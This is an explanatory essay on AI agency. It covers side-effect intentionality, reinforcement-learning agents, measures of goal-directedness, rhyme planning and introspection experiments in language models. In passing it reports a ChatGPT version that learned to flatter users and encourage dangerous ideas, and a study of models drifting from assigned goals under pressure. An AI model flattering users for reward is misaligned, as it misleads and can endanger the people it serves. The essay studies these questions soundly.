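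The wording of the story matters too. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people at first showed the usual pattern for a human agent. The researchers then removed descriptions of the agents' mental states and clarified the question about moral responsibility. The pattern reversed, and people judged good results *more* intentional than bad ones, for robots and humans alike. The researchers suggest that people assume the best about an agent unless the story gives them a reason not to. It is hard to be sure which of the two changes mattered, but Knobe's chairman does give people such a reason when he says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment.

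*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asked language models themselves to rate how intentional various side effects were. Models that had received only their initial training on text showed no strong asymmetry between good and bad side effects. After fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use, every model rated bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. Human participants in an earlier study gave bad side effects an average rating of 7.62 and good ones 4.47. So fine-tuning can make a model's answers resemble human ones, but the resemblance is not evidence that those answers are correct.

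### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Perhaps "intentionally or not" is too crude a question. Criminal lawyers often use a finer scale, and the best-known version is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws. It distinguishes four grades of fault, which for harmful results are roughly these:

- A person causes harm *purposely* if causing it is his conscious object. A chairman who starts the programme in order to ruin a rival's fishing grounds would be an example.
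- He causes it *knowingly* if he is practically certain that it will result, as Knobe's chairman presumably is.
- He causes it *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The vice-president might have told him only that the programme could well poison a river.
- He causes it *negligently* if he is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it, perhaps because he never asked what the factory would do with its waste.

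For recklessness and negligence, the person must also fall far short of the standard that we can expect of people in his position.

On this scale, someone can act purposely without thinking he will succeed. The novice with the rifle kills purposely, even though he was unlikely to hit anyone. Bratman's player hits target 1 purposely, though on Bratman's account he doesn't intend to hit it. In this respect the law's idea of purpose is closer to aiming than to planning.

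Under the Model Penal Code, a person who kills someone either purposely or knowingly commits murder. The difference matters more when one person helps another to commit a crime. The Code generally requires the helper to have the purpose of promoting the crime, so a shopkeeper who sells petrol knowing that the customer plans to commit a crime with it may not be an accomplice. But courts don't always require this purpose. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a drug deal, knowing in advance that a confederate will carry a gun, has the intent needed for aiding the gun crime too.

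Both of Knobe's chairmen belong in the same grade, since one knowingly harms the environment and the other knowingly helps it. Yet most of the participants who ranked statements for Sytsma and colleagues preferred to say that the chairman who harmed the environment acted intentionally, even though they could have said that he caused the harm knowingly.

This could matter in court. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, note that verdicts and sentences depend on both the result of an action and the person's state of mind. If jurors infer a worse state of mind *because* the result was bad, they count the same harm against the defendant twice. Jurors still need some moral judgment to apply the legal scale, since they can't otherwise decide whether a risk was unjustifiable. For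 example, a surgeon who consciously takes a substantial risk with a patient's life is not reckless if the operation is worth the risk. But jurors are supposed to apply that judgment to the risk the defendant took, without letting it affect what they think he knew or wanted.

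## A program that searches ahead in a game, and acting for a goal

Jurors can ask what a defendant knew or wanted because they assume that people know and want things, but nobody can simply assume this about a machine. A game-playing program is a good first case because its programmers can list everything that goes into its choice of a move.

Many such programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program receives the current position, makes a move, then receives the new position and a number called the reward, such as the change in its score. Nobody tells it which move was correct. Over many games, the learning procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more reward in total. In supervised learning, trainers instead provide the correct output for every input, and the procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives the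 example of AlexNet, which learned from labelled examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Unlike a move in a game, which changes the position the player faces next, the label AlexNet gives a photograph has no effect on which photograph it receives next.

### Eight points or five

In a game that lasts two moves, the player first goes left or right. Going left earns 3 points immediately, and going right earns none. The second move earns 1 or 2 points after going left, and 1 or 8 after going right.

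One kind of program stores a model of the game, which records where each move leads and how many points it earns. Before moving, the program adds up the points for every possible sequence of moves. It can get at most 3 + 2 = 5 by going left and 0 + 8 = 8 by going right, so it goes right, even though that earns nothing at first. If the 8 becomes a 4 and the model records the change, going right is worth at most 4, so the program goes left in the next game.

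Suppose also that an engineer trains a second program, by supervised learning, to copy the first program's moves from records of its earlier games. In all those records the first move is to the right, so the copier goes right. Before the change, nobody could have told the two programs apart by watching them play. After the change, the copier still goes right, because its choice doesn't depend on the points.

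A third program learns by reinforcement but has no model of the game. It uses Q-learning, a method that stores, for each move, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each move, the program corrects its estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the program's old estimate for the move it made, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the new position. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the program corrects the whole error each time. Once it has earned 8 points on the right, its estimate for that second move is 8. The next time it goes right, its estimate for going right becomes 0 + 8 = 8. Credit for a reward thus passes back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

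When the 8 becomes a 4, this program still goes right in the next two games. In the first game it lowers its estimate for the second move to 4, and in the second game it lowers its estimate for going right to 4. In the third game it goes left, which it has already learned is worth 5.

### Agents and copiers

Butlin would count the first and third programs as agents, provided their information about the game came from learning, but he would not count the copier. He is writing about minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and non-agents, which doesn't require anything as sophisticated as reflecting on one's motives.

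His starting point is a theory of Dretske's. A bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking, because pecking at such times brings food. Dretske thought this was enough to make the pecking an action. But AlexNet also learned to produce the label "panda" when it is in a state that goes with pictures of pandas, and Butlin thinks it is clearly not an agent. Like a heart, it has a function but no goal. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it must take account of what an output makes possible later. His argument is then roughly:

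1. Something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.
2. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, since it can favour a move that earns nothing now but leads to a reward later.
3. Supervised learning isn't, since it only compares each output with the correct one.
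4. So systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, and systems trained by supervised learning are not.

The second and third premises describe the two methods accurately, apart from special cases. (For example, Butlin excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because nothing they do changes their situation.) The first premise is much more doubtful.

Dennett asked why an agent's behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. Butlin answers that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. But mostly he grants Dretske's point that the behaviour has to be learned. He must therefore say that the first program isn't an agent if a programmer typed in its model of the two-move game, even though it makes the same calculation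 and also switches to the left when the 8 becomes a 4. He also thinks that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. But if the replica climbed out and asked for help, it would be hard to believe that it wasn't doing anything.

The premise also has an odd result when learning stops. Engineers often freeze a program once it plays well enough. A frozen Q-learner would keep moving right forever after the change, exactly like the copier. Butlin says that the frozen program is still an agent and the copier never was, because an action is an output with the right kind of cause. The frozen program goes right because going right used to be rewarded, while the copier goes right because that was the move in the records. Yet the records contain that move only because it used to be rewarded. Butlin admits this, but replies that only the Q-learner's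 learning was itself sensitive to reward. That difference is real, but it lies entirely in the programs' pasts, since they now respond to everything in the same way.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical that reinforcement learning produces agents. It finds some of the reasons for expecting this weak, but gives more weight to the fact that people and other animals seem to learn in a similar way.

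### Eight points as a reason

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that programs that look ahead act for reasons. Such a program represents what its moves lead to and how valuable the results are. Given its goals, these facts count in favour of some moves, and the program chooses its moves based on them.

The program fits Davidson's account well. Its record of points resembles a favourable attitude, its record of where moves lead resembles a belief, and together they cause the move. Davidson's challenge is also easier to meet here than with Larry and his haircut, because we can test whether the program went right because of the 8 points by changing the 8 and running it again. The program also recalculates before every move, which gives it something like the guidance that Frankfurt thought action required.

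In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that this is only what psychologists call goal-directed control, in which an animal or machine chooses by working out the value of possible outcomes. The Q-learner is closer to what they call habit. Parts of the human brain calculate the outcomes of movements in ways a person can't experience or reflect on, and we don't count those calculations as the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system would act for reasons if it could flexibly combine and revise its beliefs, and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether all of these abilities are necessary. If they are, a cat stalking a bird is probably not acting for a reason.

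The comparison with the brain is a weaker objection to Butlin's claim than it seems. A calculation in someone's motor system may fail to be her reason because it belongs to only a part of her. The program's calculation settles what the whole program does, so there is no larger agent whose reason it might fail to be. Butlin's claim therefore seems right if a reason is just a represented fact that favours a move and leads to it. But this doesn't show that the program has beliefs and desires like those of a driver signalling a turn.

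Looking ahead may also be unnecessary. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that programs without a model can have a kind of intent similar to fast, automatic human thought. The driver who signals out of habit is a human example. By contrast, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agents is the ability to model what their actions would bring about. That would exclude the Q-learner but not the driver, who can think about consequences even when she isn't doing so.

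### A mouse, a rock and a thermostat

Dennett said we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He thought we are justified in attributing these to a system, whatever its history, to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. It helps to think of a chess program as wanting to capture the queen, but, as Dung points out, not to think of a pocket calculator as wanting to get its sums right.

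MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a measure. Suppose that a mouse has cheese to its left or its right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Someone guessing at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but makes mistakes, can give the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. The measure takes the logarithm of the probability that each person gave to what the mouse actually did, and averages it over many runs:

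- assuming a goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- guessing: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to the cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. (So would a mouse that always ran away from it.)

A thermostat that always turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would also score 0.69, for the goal of keeping the room at 20. But "it closes a switch when the room gets cold" predicts its behaviour just as well as that goal does. Dennett's criterion therefore gives us little reason to call it an agent, unless we don't know how it works.

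The criterion must require more than that a goal can be attributed to a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves, within its framework, that this is always possible, since we can credit any system with the belief that it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. Such an attribution is useless, as the paper more or less says. A critic might add that even a useful attribution may be only a convenient fiction. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that if attributing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, this is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. The copier shows that such evidence can mislead, because anyone who treated it as trying to score points would have predicted every move correctly until the pay-offs changed.

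A different criterion would have ruled out the copier. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it slipped three quarters of the time, that chance would fall to 0.3, and a mouse that had learned this would head left. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

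Kenton and colleagues apply this to the thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but a program that has stopped learning generally isn't, which is the opposite of what Butlin says.

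Their criterion requires the system to find out about the change, and it's not always clear what counts as finding out. If editing a number in the first program's model informs the program that the pay-off has changed, perhaps reversing a wire in the thermostat informs the thermostat about the heater. The natural reply is that the program works out a new move from the new number, whereas the engineer who reverses the wire has already worked out what the thermostat should do. That seems right, but it depends on how the program calculates, and not just on whether its behaviour changes.

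The difference may be one of degree. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, and by learning from others. They consider a human more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more of an agent than a thermostat.

Dung also thinks that agency comes in degrees, but along five dimensions:

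- *goal-directedness*: aiming for certain states in many situations and maintaining them when something disturbs them;
- *autonomy*: becoming active without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
- *efficacy*: affecting the world without somebody else's help;
- *planning*: making choices that depend on one another over time, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value;
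- *intentionality*: acting for reasons, in Dung's demanding sense.

By these definitions, a thermostat has a little of the first three. It keeps a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, nobody has to prompt it, and it heats the room by itself. It doesn't plan and has no intentionality. This profile is more informative than a yes or no answer, but it can't settle Butlin's dispute with Kenton and colleagues about frozen programs, because they disagree about which dimension matters.

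Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can settle such disputes only relative to a frame of reference that we choose. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs, and they argue that each of these depends on a further choice. We can draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the heater. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if we allow that result to count as one. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

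Abel and colleagues make a good case that the question "Is it an agent?" is often incomplete until we specify a frame of reference. But it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a passenger who wants to know when she will arrive has a good reason to measure it relative to the ground. Similarly, someone who wants to know what a program will do when the pay-offs change has a reason to ask whether it would adapt.

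| Criterion | Thermostat | Program that learned its model and looks ahead | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agency, for Butlin | No, because it does not learn | Yes | No |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Hardly, because its mechanism predicts as well | Yes | Apparently, until the pay-offs change |
| Causal criterion of Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its designers | Yes, while it keeps its model up to date | No, taken alone |
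| Five dimensions of Dung | A little of the first three | Goal-directed control and planning; intentionality doubtful | Some goal-directedness, no planning |
| Frames of Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

### Whose points?

All these criteria may seem to leave out whose goal it is. The owner of the house wants the room at 20 degrees and uses the thermostat to get it. Similarly, programmers decided that a game-playing program should collect points. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes an artificial agent as an "agent-for", which serves a purpose that matters to somebody else. According to *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), critics deny that language-model agents have any goals independent of their prompts.

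The usual reply is that animals didn't choose their goals either. Dretske's bird likes pellets partly because natural selection favoured birds that liked nourishing food. Butlin argues that natural selection and learning from feedback both preserve features because of their effects. Dung thinks a theory of agency should allow agents to have different origins. If every goal that came from outside were borrowed, people would have hardly any goals of their own.

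A goal can be mine even though somebody else wanted me to have it. Breeders have spent centuries producing dogs that want to herd sheep, and the desire is still the dog's own. So it doesn't help the objection to point out that natural selection, unlike a programmer, doesn't want anything, and that the bird therefore has nobody to borrow its goal from.

Some goals also don't match anything the designers wanted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) mentions a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter its users because positive responses had brought it reward, and even encouraged some of them in dangerous ideas. Whatever it was pursuing, it can't have borrowed that goal from its developers, who didn't intend this behaviour. But a result that nobody intended isn't automatically the machine's own goal. If a badly calibrated thermostat held a room at 30 degrees when everybody wanted 20, we would call that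 a fault.

So the objection doesn't show that a program can't act for a goal. It is more convincing as an objection to the program's autonomy. A programmer can make the two-move program lose as effectively as it used to win by putting a minus sign in front of every pay-off, and nothing in the program would prevent the change. A cat acquires tastes over its lifetime that nobody planned, and they would be much harder to change.

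### A key with no door

Language-model agents usually get their goals from a prompt, and researchers have tried to measure how well they keep to them. Success alone is a poor measure, because a system can fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore asked how fully models used the abilities they had:

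goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using imprecise measurements of each block. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18. A tower of 17 centimetres would then score 2/3. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of a full score. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

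Another approach is to read what models write. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Google's Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Anthropic's Claude in 3.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But since most of the mentions came from one model, the difference may only reflect how well that model played. A program can also pursue an objective without mentioning it, as the program in the two-move game does.

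A more direct test is to pressure a model to abandon its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise a fund's profits in a simulation, then sent them messages urging them to care about emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A model that resists direct pressure but continues another model's drift behaves, in that respect, more like the copier than like a program working out what will earn the most. Some of the models that drifted, however, appeared to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

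Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. They gave models the same task many times and divided their error into bias (the same mistake each time) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Inconsistent failures are hard to explain by a hidden goal, but they don't rule out an ordinary one, since an archer whose arrows land all around the target can still be aiming at it.

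Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

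They then trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from activity inside the model. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. These mistakes may be like that of the man who pumps water into a cracked pipe, whose action made sense given what he believed. But when the researchers altered the activity at the points in the text from which they had read the grid, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and at other points in the text. In the two-move game, changing a single number in the program's model is enough to change its move, so we know the program uses that number. It is less clear that GPT-OSS-20B uses the map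 the researchers found.

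## A language model writing a couplet, and whether its output is something it does

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a clearer case of a model using what it represents. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces text one fragment at a time, so it might have improvised this line and found a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Or it might have picked "rabbit" first and built the line to lead up to it.

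To find out, the researchers used a second network that translates the model's internal activity into 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single word or idea. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the results. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", taken from a different poem, the second line ended with a different word. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the intervention made the model end its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The second network may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

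Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to the rabbit.

### Is it an intention?

On Bratman's account, an intention settles what someone will do, shapes her further planning and guides her actions. The experiment is good evidence that the model had something like the second of these, because it represented an ending and this affected which words it used to get there.

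There is less evidence that anything was settled, since two candidate words were active at once. The model also just ended its line with the planted "green", even though it didn't rhyme. A poet who wants her lines to rhyme and realises that she is heading for "green" will give up one or the other, because her intentions have to be consistent. To test for guidance, somebody could force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the model adjusted the rest so that it still ended with "rabbit".

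*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides better evidence of settling. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 answers to each. They compared a version that had only its initial training on text with one that had also been through post-training, which turns a model into an assistant. The post-trained version returned to the same topics far more often. By itself, this shows only that its answers are predictable. But the researchers also forced some answers to begin with a topic they had chosen, such as haggis. The post-trained version was then less certain how to continue than when somebody had actually asked about haggis, while the other version was more certain. So the post-trained model seems to have settled on a topic before its first word, and that topic still seems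 to have affected how it continued after the researchers replaced it.

### Looking back for the rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) look for planning in models that anyone can download. They set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and must also cause it to produce earlier words that prepare for it. A model that represents "Austin" while reading "the capital of Texas" meets only the first condition if it would have continued with "is" anyway.

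Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" if the word after that is "accountant". The largest model they analysed in this way, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually got this right. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The Qwen models were less impressive with couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark a line's approaching end became active, and the model retrieved the sound to rhyme with from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

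Maar and colleagues are more positive. They altered the internal activity of 23 models at the end of the first line and found that this changed both the rhyme and the words before it. One model had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that planning of this kind is universal, even in models with one billion parameters.

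One difficulty with this conclusion is that in most of these models, the intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line, and not at the line break after it. Changing the activity at that word may alter what the model has in effect read, rather than what it is planning to write. Ma and Rui (2026) support this suspicion in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that rhymed differently, only Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of its lines. The others still relied on the first line's last word, even Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma.

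Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. Planting a word there usually made it the first word of the new line and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, which seems right because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far more capable than these models. Together, the studies suggest that models use two methods that people also use when writing verse: some compose towards a rhyme, while others write most of the line and then look for one.

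### Bread

Anscombe's man with the squeaking saw says he was not aware of making a noise. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) describes an experiment in which models gave a similar answer about a word.

Anthropic trains its Claude models to play the part of an Assistant in conversation with a user. Users can also write the beginning of the Assistant's reply, which the model then continues. In the experiment, researchers showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the Assistant had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

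The researchers then planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before the forced word. To represent the concept, they had recorded the model's activity when it was asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, planting the matching concept made the models less likely to disown the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. A model that accepted the word also made up a reason why it had come to mind. The researchers found no similar effect when they planted the concept after the forced word, while the model was processing the question about it.

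The model's answer depended on its own state before the word "bread" appeared, though it could have answered by rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" was a likely reply. The answer is therefore a little like practical knowledge, which doesn't rest on observation.

But Anscombe thought that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", and the planted concept did not cause the word, because the researchers put the word there themselves. So the model's answer depended on whether its earlier state matched the word, not on whether that state had produced it. Landry's patient made a related mistake about his arm. Both cases fit Sarah Paul's view that we infer what we are doing from our intentions. The made-up reasons are less peculiar to machines, since Davidson's poisoner could also be wrong about why he killed Charles.

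G. and Lindsey obtained a similar result with Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model to answer a question and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. They then swapped the stored activity for the question with activity for a different one. In all eight domains they tried, this could make the model report interference that had not happened. It could also hide real interference. The swap worked even after the answer was finished, so the model apparently compares its answer with the stored question only when it has to report. The man at the pump, by contrast, seems to know what he is doing all along. But he need not be thinking about it, and often our only evidence that a person knew what he was doing is that he can answer when asked.

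*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) criticises a related experiment, in which models report whether they notice a planted thought. It argues that planting any thought may push a model towards answering yes. The Anthropic researchers had tested for this with unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no such push. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models never claimed to detect a planted thought when there was none. This doesn't answer the criticism, because nothing had been planted in those trials that could push the models towards yes. The bread experiment is less vulnerable to the criticism, since a general push towards yes should also have appeared when the researchers planted the concept after the word.

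### A word, a message or a command

A language model has no body to move, so its basic actions, if it has any, must be something other than bodily movements.

One candidate for a model's most basic action is producing a single fragment of text. The model writes a message by writing its words, and issues a command by writing it out, so everything else it does seems to depend on producing fragments. But the network only assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and a simple program then picks one, often partly at random. It would also be strange to say that a model intentionally produces "rab" on the way to "rabbit". Davidson could instead describe it as producing whatever fragment comes next in the word, just as he described people as moving their fingers in the way needed to tie a lace.

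A whole line or message may be a better candidate for something the model does than any fragment of it, just as a signature is a better candidate than each of its loops. If a model represents the rhyme word "rabbit" before it starts the line, and the other words depend on this, the line has a unity that its fragments lack. Whether this happens depends on the model and the occasion. If a model writes most of the line before looking for a rhyme, there is less reason to say that it produced the line as a whole.

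A language-model agent deletes a file by issuing a command. If Davidson's view of bodily movements also applies to the agent's output, the agent never does more than produce text, and other software executes the command. Issuing the command and deleting the file would then be one action under two descriptions, if it is an action at all.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text alone. A user has to find the right prompt and check the result, so van Lier treats the text as a joint product and the model as a dependent part of a "collaborative agent". This describes much everyday use well, but it is less clear that needing a prompt stops the output from being something the model does. A witness's answers are her own even though she speaks only when a lawyer asks her a question.

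### Permission denied

Suppose an AI agent issues a command to delete some old logs, and the operating system refuses because the agent lacks permission. Did the agent try to delete them? Philosophers developed their accounts of trying for people, so applying them here is a thought experiment and not a finding about any system.

Someone who thinks that trying is an event can most obviously point to the agent's issuing of the command, which happened at a particular time and had causes and at least one effect, an error message. This case resembles that of the man who tries to stop a flood by starting a pump. A case closer to Landry's patient, or to a completely paralysed one, would be one in which the software crashes after the network has done its calculation but before any text comes out. O'Shaughnessy would presumably look for the trying inside the network. But suppose the network has just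 given a probability of 0.7 to the first fragment of the command and 0.3 to the first fragment of a question to the user, and neither has been picked yet. It seems wrong to say that the agent was already trying to delete the logs, and "70 per cent trying" makes no sense.

On Ruben's account, the agent tried to delete the logs if it would have deleted them intentionally under the right conditions. We can test part of this more directly than we could with a person, because an engineer can restore the system to the moment when it issued the command, grant the permission and let it continue. If the logs disappear, the agent would have deleted them, but the test doesn't show that it would have done so *intentionally*. Ludwig's account raises the same problem, because he thinks trying to delete the logs is doing something with the intention of deleting them. So we can use these accounts to judge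 whether a system that has intentions was trying, but not whether it has any.

### Hamlet and the actor

If something acts when a language model produces text, it could be the network, the running instance or the character. The network is the set of numbers that training has fixed. An instance is one run of the network on one conversation or task. The character is usually the Assistant.

The network does the calculating, and the same network can write the Assistant's lines, the user's lines or a pirate's. Some writers, including Murray Shanahan, have therefore compared it to a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. One network can also serve many conversations at once, and might be helping one person delete some files while helping another recover the same files. If a single agent intended both, its plans would be inconsistent. The network also keeps no trace of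 these conversations unless somebody trains it further.

An instance is easier to fit into a philosophy of particular actions. It starts at a certain time, and the text it has produced affects what it produces next. In the couplet experiment, the representation of "rabbit" belonged to one run, not to the network in general. But instances are odd individuals, because an engineer can copy one halfway through a sentence and the two copies may finish it differently. If the original had a plan, both copies seem to have it.

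There are also reasons to choose the character. Users converse with the Assistant, and the question about "bread" was about what the Assistant had meant to say. Macar and colleagues find that models detect planted thoughts best when they are playing an assistant. G. and Lindsey think post-training may move the model from simulating the Assistant to *enacting* it. Their main evidence comes from five models that read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was more certain how to continue its own answers than the other models' answers, and for Llama the effect was largest when the text appeared in the Assistant's turn. The version of Llama without post-training showed almost no such difference.

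This is suggestive, but a model might be more confident about its own text only because the text is predictable to it. G. and Lindsey show that predictable text makes a model more certain about what comes next, even before post-training. They also found that models recognised their own text when both writer and reader were playing a pirate, which counts somewhat against identifying the agent with the Assistant in particular.

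A character can't do anything in the real world by itself. When an actor plays Hamlet, the killing of Polonius is fictional, but the actor really does walk across the stage and say the lines. Similarly, if a model playing the Assistant deletes a file, the file is really gone, and a fictional character can't have deleted it. If anything acted on that occasion, the model instance seems the best candidate. The character may still be the best guide to what the instance will do, just as knowing the play is the best way to predict what the actor will do.

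### A library that talks

The choice of verb can easily beg the question of whether a language model's output is something it does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already presents ChatGPT as a speaker. "Write" and "disown" have the same effect.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the agency that moral responsibility requires. The argument goes roughly like this:

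1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To do this, it must have states that are about something *for it*, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. A language model's states are about something only for the people who interpret them, like a thermometer's reading of 22°C, and it doesn't take its outputs as its own.
4. So language models aren't morally responsible for anything.

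Keshet adds that picking the next fragment at random is not choosing it. That is clearly right but proves little, because engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable fragment, and nobody would say that this makes the model an agent. If a model does anything like choosing, we should look for it in how the model arrives at the probabilities. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, those probabilities depended on a word that was still several words away. Keshet also describes models as learning only from text that people have written. This is true of their initial training, but reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to how well its own text scores.

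Keshet's third premise, that producing an output involves no self-reference or ownership, is harder to assess. The experiments with "bread" and haggis show that some models distinguish their own words from words that somebody else inserted into their responses. Keshet could answer that a bank's computer also distinguishes its own records from forged ones, and doesn't own them in any sense that matters. Even if the whole argument succeeds, its conclusion is about responsibility, and something can act without being morally responsible, as a cat does when it stalks a bird.

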